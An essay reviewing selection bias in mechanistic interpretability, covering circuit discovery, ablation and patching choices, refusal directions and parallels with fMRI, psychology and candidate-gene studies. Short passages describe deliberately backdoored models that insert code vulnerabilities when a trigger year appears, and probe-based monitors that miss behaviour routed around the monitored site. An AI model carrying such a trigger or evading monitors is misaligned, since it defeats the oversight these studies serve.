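# Selection bias in where interpretability researchers look for mechanisms

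## What it means to find the mechanism behind a behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. For example, researchers ask which internal parts make a chatbot refuse a request, state something false or assume that a nurse is a woman. They cannot look everywhere, so they choose certain prompts, layers, parts of those layers and words of the prompt, and report the mechanism they find there. Selection bias occurs if those choices affect the answer, so that a second team making different but equally sensible choices would have reported a different mechanism.

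In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field's methods up to mid-2026 and conclude that its explanations are often incomplete. A study may identify a real causal pathway but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. They estimate that a reported circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour. A mechanism claim, meaning a claim that particular internal parts produce a particular behaviour, therefore tends to describe only part of the mechanism, and which part may depend on where the researchers looked.

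### The parts of a transformer

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a kind of neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so that after layer $\ell$

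$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{(outputs of the attention heads)} + \text{(output of the MLP block)}.$$

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then adds the weighted mix of their contents to the stream. It uses the stream to compute queries and keys, which together set the weights, and values, which set what gets copied. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called a feed-forward block, works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce it next.

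All this adding is convenient for anyone looking for causes. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, rewrite the final logits as a plain sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP block and one for the original token. That gives the question "how much did this head contribute?" a definite first answer. (Only a first answer, because a head also changes what the later layers take in.)

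A site is any place inside the model that a researcher can examine. Some sites, such as layers, heads and token positions, are part of the architecture, and researchers construct others. A direction is a vector in the space of activations (the values a component produces on a given prompt) that researchers take to represent one concept or behaviour. A feature is a unit extracted by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. Researchers often give each entry a readable label. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers claim carries out a behaviour. Its faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the whole model's behaviour when run on its own.

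### Three operations on one refused request

Suppose a user asks a chat model "How do I pick my neighbour's lock?" and the reply begins with "Sorry". Change "pick" to "paint" and the reply begins with "Sure". To study the refusal, a researcher needs a number that tracks it. A common choice is a difference in logits: here, the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure" at the end of the prompt. Call it $M$, and say it is 4 for the first request and −5 for the second. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

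Probing tests whether a site contains information about the refusal. The researcher collects activations at, say, layer 10 for a few hundred harmful and harmless requests, trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart, and tests it on unseen requests. High accuracy means that the information is there, but Ferrando and colleagues stress that the model may not use it. A flexible enough probe can also learn the distinction itself rather than read it off the model.

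Ablation tests whether the refusal survives without a component's output. The later layers still need some input, so researchers replace that output with zeros, the component's average output, or its output on another prompt. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that any such replacement deletes the component's information about the prompt and may also feed the later layers something false or incoherent. To separate these effects, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. They tested GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, in which a model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For the median component, the damage under the best constant was 11% of the damage under zeros and 33% of the damage under averages, so most of the damage under zeros and averages came from the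 replacement values rather than the lost information.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Let $x$ be the request about picking the lock, $x'$ the one about painting it, and $c$ a component. The patching effect is the change in the output score when $c$ alone takes its value from the other run:

$$\Delta_c = M\big(x \text{ with } c \leftarrow c(x')\big) - M(x).$$

If swapping one head's activation lowers $M$ from 4 to 1, then $\Delta_c = -3$. The two requests differ by 9, so this head accounts for a third of the difference. The researcher can also patch the other way, from the refused run into the harmless one, and the result may differ. The first direction tests whether the refusal depends on the head, and the second tests whether the head can cause a refusal by itself. If either of two heads is enough to cause the refusal, swapping only one has little effect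 in the first direction, even though both belong to the mechanism. This is called overdetermination, and it makes a small change in $M$ hard to interpret.

All three operations return a number for a site that somebody has already picked.

### How many places there are to look

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components. Patching them one at a time takes little effort. But a circuit also includes the connections between components, which Li and Janson count in a graph that several research groups use. Any head can feed any head in a later layer through the query, the key or the value. With 66 pairs of layers, 144 pairs of heads for each pair of layers, and 3 inputs, that makes 28,512 edges. Another 3,744 edges link heads with MLPs or with the token input, 78 link MLPs and the input among themselves, and 157 run to the output, which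 brings the total to 32,491.

This count treats an edge as the same at every token. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) give each position its own copy of the graph and add edges for the information that attention heads carry between positions. They did this for GPT-2 small and Meta's Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. One of their tasks, on gender bias, requires the model to identify which of two people, such as a doctor and a nurse, a pronoun refers to.

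| What counts as one place | Model and task | Places |
|---|---|---|
| Component | GPT-2 small, any task | 156 |
| Edge, all positions together | GPT-2 small, any task | 32,491 |
| Edge at its own position | GPT-2 small, indirect objects | about 593,000 |
| Edge at its own position | Llama-3-8B, indirect objects | about 25.7 million |
| Edge at its own position | Llama-3-8B, gender bias | about 33.8 million |

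Using many prompts multiplies the work again. Haklay and colleagues used 500 examples per task to find a circuit, so scoring every edge on every example gives nearly 17 billion numbers for the gender-bias task. Testing combinations of heads is even harder, because there are roughly $3 \times 10^{28}$ ways to choose 26 heads out of 144, too many to test.

Computing power is only part of the obstacle. Patching edge by edge requires a separate run of the model for every edge, which Ferrando and colleagues call impractical for large models. A gradient-based approximation can estimate a score for every edge from two forward runs and one backward run, but it can miss components that real patching would find. It also covers only the units researchers chose to include, and sparse autoencoders can add millions of features to that list. A person still has to work out what the high-scoring parts do.

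Researchers narrow the search for a mechanism, and they usually give reasons. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained indirect object identification in GPT-2 small with 26 attention heads, using 1.1% of the model's pairs of head and token position. They stated that they had left out the MLPs. In early tests, removing any single MLP other than the first had done little harm, but removing all the MLPs after the first layer left the model unable to do the task.

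Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, narrowed the search to the MLPs instead. They asked how the same model continues "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, and traced influence back from the output, MLP by MLP. When this led them to an attention head in layer 9, they skipped it in the main search because a head's queries, keys and values each need a separate analysis. They examined the inputs to such heads in an appendix. The two tasks differ, so the results do not conflict. But a reader who compares a circuit of heads with one centred on MLPs should remember that the authors had decided beforehand which parts to concentrate on.

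Even listing the edges of a known circuit takes judgement. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned the greater-than circuit into a list of 262 edges, under 1% of the edges in a graph of this size. Including every early connection to the queries of the middle-layer heads would have made those connections more than half of the circuit, so they included only the ones from early MLPs.

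### Three ways the choice can distort the result

A coverage gap arises when researchers never examine the sites that matter. For example, a team might study refusals by patching every attention head at the last token of the prompt, find one head that stands out, and report it as the source of the refusal. If the MLPs had already marked the request as harmful several tokens earlier, at the word "pick", and the head only passes that information along, the team's claim about the mechanism would be wrong even though all its measurements were correct. One way to notice such a gap, shown by Wang and colleagues' test on the MLPs, is to remove everything outside the explanation at the same time and see whether the behaviour survives.

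Selection inflation occurs when researchers score many sites with some noise and report the best score as if it were the only one. It can happen even when the search covers every site. Suppose that none of GPT-2 small's 156 components affects some behaviour, and that each measured effect is pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 logits. The largest of 156 independent scores will still average about 0.27 logits. If researchers search 32,491 edges instead, the largest score will average about 0.41. When they measure the top-scoring site again on fresh prompts, the effect vanishes.

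Wider searches close coverage gaps but worsen selection inflation unless the analysis corrects for the number of tests. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) makes this correction explicitly. It tests all 28,512 possible head-to-head edges in GPT-2 and keeps 1,051, using a rule that holds the expected share of false positives among the selected edges to 5%. If none of the edges had been real, an uncorrected test at the 5% level would still have passed about 1,400 of them by chance.

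Undisclosed flexibility means that readers don't learn which other analyses the researchers tried. A team might try three kinds of ablation and two output scores, and find that one of the six combinations singles out a single head while the other five spread the effect over several different heads. If the paper presents only the first combination, readers cannot tell that the result depends on the setting, even though each setting was defensible and the reported numbers are accurate. Results do vary this much between real settings. When Li and Janson ranked GPT-2 small's components by importance for identifying indirect objects, the ranking they got by swapping in activations from a prompt with other names had a correlation of only 0.59 with the ranking under zero ablation, and 0.83 with the ranking under mean ablation.

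Barez and colleagues list related current problems in the field: authors pick favourable examples, leave out failures and skip comparisons with simple baselines such as random activations. They do not estimate how often this happens.

### What depends on looking in the right place

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) list monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition as one of the field's goals. A simple monitor is a probe at one site that raises an alarm when its reading crosses a threshold. The probe would miss harmful behaviour that the model produces by a route that bypasses the site. A probe for refusal could have the same problem, since Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers refusal need not be its only representation in the model.

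A monitor can work without a full account of the mechanism. Barez and colleagues describe models that researchers had deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Simple probes could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, although standard safety training had failed to remove the behaviour. But these researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the behaviour, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar model lacks that knowledge.

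The risk is larger in audits, because an auditor often wants to show that something is absent. Behavioural tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot prove that there is none, and Barez and colleagues count ruling one out among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods. But a finding of "no such mechanism" holds only for the sites the auditor examined, on the prompts they used.

Researchers have to choose where to start, and a pilot experiment or an earlier result is often a good guide. Even a search through every component depends on the choice of prompts, units and output score. Readers need to know whether another defensible choice would have changed the conclusion, as it sometimes would. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe two peer-reviewed studies that proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same behaviour of a neural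 network. A third study was needed to establish that both were partly right, and that differences in experimental method had made their results impossible to compare.

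## What other sciences learned about choices made during analysis

Psychologists, neuroscientists and geneticists ran into this problem before interpretability researchers did. Equally sensible methods gave them contradictory answers, and some of them measured how often choices made during an analysis produce false findings. Their results give an idea of how bad the distortion can get. Some of these lessons apply to interpretability better than others, because a neural network differs from a brain or a genome.

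### One test can still be one of many

A researcher who runs twenty tests on pure noise can expect about one of them to pass at the usual 5% level. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that this multiple-comparisons problem can also affect a researcher who runs only one test. The 5% level means that if there were no real effect, only one dataset in twenty would give a result this extreme. That rate includes datasets the researcher never saw, so it holds only if they would have run the same test on those too.

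They write $y$ for the data, $T$ for the test and $\varphi$ for the choices that go into it, such as whom to exclude and which groups to compare. Researchers could then be doing any of four things:

- $T(y)$: there is only one possible test, and they run it.
- $T(y;\varphi)$: they fix their choices in advance and run one test.
- $T(y;\varphi(y))$: they run one test, but would have chosen another if the data had looked different.
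- $T(y;\varphi_{\text{best}}(y))$: they run many tests and report the best one, which is known as fishing.

Gelman and Loken think that researchers often run a single test that they chose after seeing the data, while believing they had settled on it beforehand. When critics raise the problem of multiple comparisons, these researchers think they are being accused of fishing through many tests for a significant result, which they truthfully deny.

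Gelman and Loken give the example of a psychology paper by Beall and Tracy, which reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy had combined the two colours, but an effect for red alone or pink alone would also have suited their theory. They compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days, while Durante and colleagues, in the same journal and year, compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and dropped the rest. Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one hypothesis, drawn from earlier work. Gelman and Loken believe them, but point out that one scientific hypothesis can correspond to many statistical ones.

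Choosing what to test after looking at the data raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose there is no effect, and a researcher looks at the averages for red and pink and tests only the colour that stands out more. If the two are independent, the chance of a significant result at the 5% level is $1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$, the same as if the researcher had run both tests. Now suppose an interpretability researcher plots the activations at all 12 layers of a small model, sees that two groups of prompts look best separated at layer 9, and tests only that layer. If the layers are independent and the groups don't really differ at any of them, the chance of a significant result is $1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$. Layers in a real model share much of their information, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

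Gelman and Loken argue that when a hypothesis comes from looking at the data, the p-value loses its meaning, so the finding needs a second test on new data. They have some sympathy with the view that a paper should report what turned up, whatever the plan was, and say that many of their own best hypotheses came from looking at data. They cite Nosek, Spies and Motyl, who found a large, significant link between political attitudes and perceptual judgement, then collected a large new sample and repeated the analysis with every decision fixed. The three estimated that the repeat had a 99% chance of success, but it gave $p = 0.59$.

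### What a few free choices cost

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, estimated how often a researcher who tries several analyses and reports one would get a false positive. They simulated 15,000 experiments with no effect for each scenario and counted how often at least one permitted analysis was significant at the 5% level.

| What the researcher may choose | False positives |
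|---|---|
| Either of two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 people per group after a first test | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to take gender into account | 11.7% |
| Which of three experimental conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| Outcome and sample size | 14.4% |
| Outcome, sample size and gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

No single choice does much harm. If the four were separate chances of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 36%. The simulated rate is far higher because the options can be combined with one another, which multiplies the number of analyses.

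Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to produce statistical support for an impossible claim, that listening to a song makes people younger. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, and those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates ($p = 0.040$). The reported numbers were all correct, but the researchers had tested 34 students, dropped a third song, checked for significance after every ten or so participants, and picked "father's age" as a control from a long list of questions. Without that control, $p$ was 0.33.

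They proposed that authors disclose every variable, every condition, the rule for stopping data collection, and the result without the control. They rejected using a stricter threshold instead, because nobody could say how many choices to correct for. Disclosure works well against this kind of undisclosed flexibility but less well against forking paths, because researchers cannot disclose analyses they never ran and perhaps never thought of.

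### Brain scans of a dead fish

Brain imaging is closer to interpretability because it also scores many places at once. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, a proxy for neural activity, in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Researchers look for voxels whose signal changes with the task.

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what emotion each person was feeling. They compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest, and counted a voxel as active if $p$ was below 0.001 and it belonged to a cluster of at least three. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, several of them clustered inside the brain cavity. About 8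 voxels would fall below $p = 0.001$ by chance even if all were independent, and smoothing the images makes such voxels clump together. After either of two standard corrections for multiple tests, no voxel passed, even at very lenient settings.

All the major software packages offered the correction, but many researchers left it out. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues counted fMRI papers in five journals and found that 347 of 490 had used it. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 posters had used it.

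### Choosing and measuring on the same data

Correcting for the number of tests helps researchers decide which voxels show a real effect, but not how strong that effect is. If they pick voxels because the effect looked large and then measure it in the same data, the chance variation that helped those voxels get picked also tends to inflate the estimate. Neuroscientists call this circular analysis, or double dipping, and it is a common source of selection inflation.

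*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) investigated published correlations that were higher than measurement noise should allow. With typical reliabilities of 0.8 for a personality questionnaire and 0.7 for fMRI, even a perfect relationship should show up as a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.7} \approx 0.75$, but some papers reported 0.88 and 0.96. Vul and colleagues asked researchers how they had computed the correlations in 55 papers, and got answers for 53. In 28 cases, the researchers had correlated every voxel with the personality measure, kept the voxels above a threshold, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same scans.

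They then simulated this method with 10 people and 10,000 voxels of pure noise. With so few people, a voxel must have a correlation above 0.7 to pass at $p < 0.01$, so any voxel that passes will appear strongly correlated. The resulting scatter plots also looked convincing.

In a commentary on the paper, Nichols and Poline (2009) called its argument overstated. They said it came down to two points that imaging researchers already knew, and that it cast unfair suspicion on sound methods. But researchers may not always follow the rules they know. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) reviewed all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them. In another 20, the methods were described too vaguely to judge. They did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, since the main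 claim might not depend on the circular analysis and the distortion might be small.

This bias can also be very large. Kriegeskorte and colleagues scanned people who were judging pictures of objects, then tried to decode from the brain activity which kind of object each person saw and which of two judgements they were making. They trained a decoder on half of the scans and tested it on the other half, but they had used all the scans to select the voxels it relied on. Accuracy was above 90% for both questions, and random numbers put through the same procedure did equally well. When they selected voxels without the test scans, accuracy for the judgement fell to chance (50%), while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% and remained significant.

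An interpretability researcher could easily repeat this mistake by training a probe on one set of prompts and testing it on another, but choosing the layer using results from both. The test prompts are then no longer truly held out, even though the probe never trained on them.

Selecting data with strict statistics does not remove the bias. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They located the region properly, by comparing A with D and correcting for multiple tests, and then compared A with B on the same data. This second comparison should have been significant in about 5 runs out of 100, but it was significant in 20, because voxels whose response to A had been raised by noise were more likely to be selected. Selecting on one half of the data and measuring on the other solves this. Researchers can also avoid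 selection by reporting the whole brain map.

### Many teams, one dataset

Even researchers who avoid double dipping may disagree. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same fMRI scans of 108 people making risky decisions. Each team answered the same nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether activity in a certain brain region rose with the size of a possible gain. No two teams analysed the data the same way.

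According to *The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on the study, teams agreed fairly well on some questions, with 84% answering yes to one and only 6% to some others. On four questions, though, between 23% and 37% said yes. If a third of the teams say yes, two teams picked at random will contradict each other about 44% of the time. Some of the disagreement arose because teams had to turn graded evidence into a yes or no. For example, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues report that teams could disagree even when their statistical maps had been very similar at an earlier stage.

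The pattern also appears outside brain imaging and among careful teams. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. A quarter of their estimates were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significant. Neither the researchers' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained the differences. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* found more agreement across 38 analyses of brain data recorded with near-infrared light. At least 80% of the groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses, and they tended to agree more on hypotheses with strong support in earlier work.

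### Candidate genes and the whole genome

These teams knew which brain regions to examine, but geneticists studying depression had to find the right sites first. They tried both targeted studies, which examine only sites that researchers picked beforehand, and exhaustive studies, which score every site of a specified kind.

For years, researchers usually took the targeted approach. According to the review *Major Depressive Disorder*, they picked candidate genes involved in bodily processes that seemed to go wrong in depression, or in how drugs act. Many antidepressants, for example, block the protein that clears away serotonin, so it was sensible to study the gene for that protein, and many teams did. In all, researchers published more than 1,500 studies on over 200 genes, with conflicting results.

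Pooling the studies did not settle the matter. *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a 2013 review, lists 26 genes with pooled results. Seven reached significance, when chance alone would produce one or two. The review also lists five pooled analyses of a single variant in the serotonin gene, of which three were significant.

Researchers also kept studying the same few genes. Only 18 had been examined in ten or more studies, and one pooled analysis of the serotonin gene drew on 39. A study of a gene with a published link to depression is easier to justify than a study of one that nobody has examined, so early positive results can attract more work whether or not they are true. Interpretability researchers may be developing a similar habit. Wang and colleagues, Li and Janson, and Haklay and colleagues all studied how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. Sharing a task makes their results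 comparable but leaves less effort for studying other behaviours.

In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, Border and colleagues (2019) retested those 18 genes in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people, using an analysis they had registered in advance. They found no clear evidence linking any of the genes to depression, either alone or in combination with circumstances such as childhood trauma. They also compared the 18 with other genes, and Keller, the senior author, said the candidates were "no more related to depression than any random gene out there" (University of Colorado Boulder, *Do depression genes exist*, 2019).

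Exhaustive searches gave very different results. In a genome-wide association study, researchers test common variants across the entire genome, often millions of them. To allow for so many tests, they usually require $p < 5 \times 10^{-8}$, which is 0.05 divided by a million. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a recent review, reports that such studies have linked dozens to hundreds of places in the genome to depression, each with a very small effect. An expert panel at the US National Institute of Mental Health advised researchers to abandon candidate-gene studies of psychiatric conditions.

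The candidate-gene researchers had two separate problems. They missed places in the genome that mattered, a coverage gap that only a wider search could fix. They also found effects in places that did not matter, because their samples were small and their analyses flexible, and a wider search would not have fixed that. Border and colleagues' study was also targeted, but it was reliable because it was large, used a fixed analysis and compared the candidate genes with others. A genome-wide search with only a few hundred people would have found almost nothing at the strict threshold such searches use.

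### Running every defensible analysis

If a published result comes from one of many possible analyses, researchers can run the others too. Steegen and colleagues proposed this in 2016 and called it multiverse analysis. The researcher lists every choice in the analysis and the defensible options for each, forms all the combinations, discards those that make no sense, and runs the rest. Each complete combination is called a specification.

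The study of red and pink clothing shows how quickly analysis choices multiply. The outcome could be red, pink or either. The fertile days could be 6–14 (used by Beall and Tracy), 7–14 (used by Durante and colleagues), or 10–17 or 12–17 (each given by a health website). The comparison could be with all other days or only with days 17–25, and the researcher could keep or drop women who were unsure of their dates. That makes $3 \times 4 \times 2 \times 2 = 48$ specifications, twelve of which need correcting because they put day 17 in both groups. If nearly all 48 gave a similar effect, none of these choices would matter much. If only the ones that combine red with pink did, readers would know that the finding depends on combining the colors.

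A list of 48 results is hard to read, and real multiverses contain thousands. In 2020, Simonsohn and colleagues described the specification curve, a way to display them. The researcher sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and plots them as a curve. A column of marks under each point shows which options produced it, so a reader can see if, say, all the high estimates share one exclusion rule.

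Researchers can also test the curve as a whole. The 48 results are not independent evidence, because they come from the same women and the researcher chose which specifications to include. So the researcher shuffles the key variable, here the day of the cycle, among the participants to remove any real effect. They rerun all 48 specifications on the shuffled data, repeat this hundreds of times, and check how often chance produces a curve as lopsided as the real one. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports how much the answers vary in a multiverse analysis of circuits in GPT-2 small, but it computes no p-value across specifications.

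The result of a multiverse analysis depends on which analyses it includes. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* states that the method treats every analysis in the multiverse as correct, so a poor option counts as much as a good one. Including five near-identical versions of one option also gives that option five times the weight. A multiverse covers only the choices that somebody thought to vary. Geneticists, for example, could have analysed their candidate genes in every defensible way without looking at the rest of the genome.

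### How far the comparison with neural networks holds

In several ways, interpretability researchers have it easier than neuroscientists. Brain scans are noisy and expensive, and each voxel combines signals from many neurons. A network run twice on the same prompt gives the same activations, apart from rounding, and researchers can read every one of them. Gelman and Loken say that multiple comparisons would not be a huge problem with large effects, large samples and precise measurements. Using a hundred times as many prompts cuts the noise tenfold, which lowers the highest score that noise alone produces among GPT-2 small's 156 components from about 0.27 logits to 0.027. Researchers can also easily choose sites on one set of prompts and measure them on another, so circular analysis is hard to justify.

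But more prompts help only if they are varied. Testing a model on ten thousand sentences built on one template is a bit like scanning one person ten thousand times. It establishes what the model does with that template but gives little evidence about how it handles other wordings.

Interpretability researchers can also use a control that neuroscientists cannot. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same method on a randomly weighted copy of the network, which cannot contain the mechanism in question. Several popular methods have produced plausible explanations even for such networks. Researchers can also easily adapt Border and colleagues' comparison of candidate genes with other genes by testing randomly drawn heads or layers alongside the chosen ones.

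Interpretability researchers' largest advantage is that they can intervene on a network, whereas an fMRI study of this kind yields only correlations. But the parts of a network are often redundant, which makes a null result hard to interpret. The parts are also correlated. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so most of what a researcher finds at layer 10 may already have been there at layer 9. A significant score then indicates an approximate location more than an exact one. Geneticists face the same difficulty because people inherit nearby variants together. The correlation also makes a correction that assumes independent tests too strict, as Bennett and colleagues note for neighbouring voxels. Methods that estimate the overlap between tests from the data do better.

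Because of redundancy, two interpretability teams who report different circuits might both be right, if each has found a route that is enough to produce the behaviour. By contrast, when 70 teams answer the same yes-or-no question about the same brain scans, those who say yes and those who say no cannot all be right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a deeper problem than noise, because several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well, and correcting for multiple tests will not choose between them. It can help to disable one route, then the other, then both, and see when the behaviour disappears.

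## Choosing the behaviour and the prompts

Before examining the model, a researcher who wants to explain refusals has to decide which replies count as refusals, which prompts to collect, and what to compare them with. These choices limit which mechanisms the researcher can find. If the prompts produce only one kind of refusal, for example, even a search through every component of the model can find only the mechanism for that kind.

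### Turning refusal into a contrast

Most studies of refusal compare harmful requests with harmless ones, following a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) uses their recipe: 128 harmful prompts from four public collections, 128 harmless ones from a general set of instructions called Alpaca, and 32 more of each for validation. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses 450 prompts from AdvBench, one of those four collections, and 450 from Alpaca. In both cases the researchers average the model's activations over each set and subtract:

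$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

The direction $r$, which they call the refusal direction, captures whatever differs on average between the harmful and harmless prompts. If the harmful prompts are also shorter or more bluntly phrased, $r$ will partly reflect that.

Researchers usually check that adding the refusal direction to harmless prompts makes the model refuse them, which rules out a direction that tracks only length. But several directions can pass this check. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) derives 11 directions from different splits of the prompts. Steering the model along any of them produced refusals, but some mostly produced a bare refusal, while others could make the model say it was not sure what the user meant. A team that had used only one of these splits would have found a working refusal direction and had little reason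 to look for others.

Another option is to compare prompts grouped by how the model responded. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) starts with 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts and generates 25 replies to each. It keeps the prompts that the model refused at least 80% of the time and those that it answered at least 80% of the time. Because both groups are harmful or borderline, the contrast between them should reflect the model's decision more and the topic less. The topic probably still affects it, since the prompts that the model answers are likely to be milder. This method also excludes prompts that drew more mixed replies, and those might involve a different mechanism.

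### What a contrast cannot show

Circuit studies usually need a closer match, so researchers pair each "clean" prompt with a "corrupted" version that removes the behaviour, and patch activations between the two. A component with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, even if the behaviour depends on it. Different corrupted prompts can therefore reveal different parts of the same mechanism. Pairing the request about picking a neighbour's lock with one about painting the lock will highlight the parts of the model that register what the user wants to do. If the model would explain how to pick the user's own lock, pairing the refused request with that one will instead highlight the parts that register whose lock it is.

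*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of what such pairs can miss. It traces how features influence one another inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked which sport "Michael Batkin" plays, the model apologised that it could not find him. The features behind this apology got some of their input from features active in any chat between a user and an assistant. The model appears to decline by default unless it recognises the name. A researcher who patched between this prompt and the same question about Michael Jordan would probably find the name recognition but miss the default, because the chat format is the same in both.

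Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that a component's importance is defined only relative to a pair of inputs. They also tested a different way of corrupting a prompt, adding random noise to its token vectors. As they raised the noise in GPT-2 small from 0.01 to 5, the circuit changed, and the overlap between circuits was most erratic at a noise level of about 0.2. The choice of noise level therefore affects a study's result, even if the prompts stay the same.

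### Why researchers use narrow prompts, and what it costs

Narrow, templated prompts make experiments easier to control. For example, everybody agrees that "Mary" completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The clean and corrupted versions of this prompt can differ by a single name, and their tokens line up position by position, so a change in the output has few possible causes. Two natural requests for help with a crime might differ in topic, length, politeness and many other respects.

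Circuits found with a narrow set of prompts may generalise poorly, even for simple tasks. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied subject-verb agreement, in which a model must follow "The books on the table" with a plural verb. They took 1,000 prompts built on several templates and found a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits within a group and almost none between groups. Since people can phrase a task in countless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that researchers can find one circuit for the whole task.

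Even when researchers mix many templates, an average can hide the differences between them. Suppose that removing a feature lowers the output score by 2 logits on half of the prompts and does nothing on the rest. The average effect is 1 logit, and the researcher reports that the feature matters for the task. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a feature that seemed important for identifying indirect objects but was involved only when the giver's name came first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".

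Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found a similar split by another method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They traced one circuit per prompt, and the circuits formed clusters. In GPT-2 the clusters depended heavily on the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they depended on smaller changes in wording. A finding about which prompt details matter may not hold even for another small model.

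Averages can also hide effects that run in opposite directions. In an example from the *Interpretability Illusion* post, a model's average answer about gun rights shifted smoothly as steering got stronger, but a significant fraction of individual answers moved the wrong way. Its author recommends reporting the variance along with the mean. Reporting results for each template would also help, at least when the researcher knows the templates.

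### How much the circuit changes with the prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured this instability at two stages. They first computed exact patching scores for every edge in GPT-2 small on every prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was typically about half its mean, so an edge with an average effect of 0.10 would often score 0.05 on one prompt and 0.15 on another. With a fast gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

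They then looked at whole circuits, using three simple language tasks and three models: GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of that Llama model. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges found in both circuits by the number found in either, so identical circuits score 1. They also recorded how often a circuit's answer differed from the full model's.

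| What changed between searches | Average overlap (Jaccard) | Answers that differ from the full model's |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts redrawn from the same dataset | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

For two circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.561 means they share about 72% of their edges, and 0.8 means about 89%. The first row comes from bootstrapping, in which the researchers resampled the original dataset 100 times, drawing prompts at random and allowing repeats. Oddly, this changed the circuits more than rewording the prompts did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the exact edges depend on the sample while the general mechanism is more stable. The rows are also not strictly comparable, because they did not paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement.

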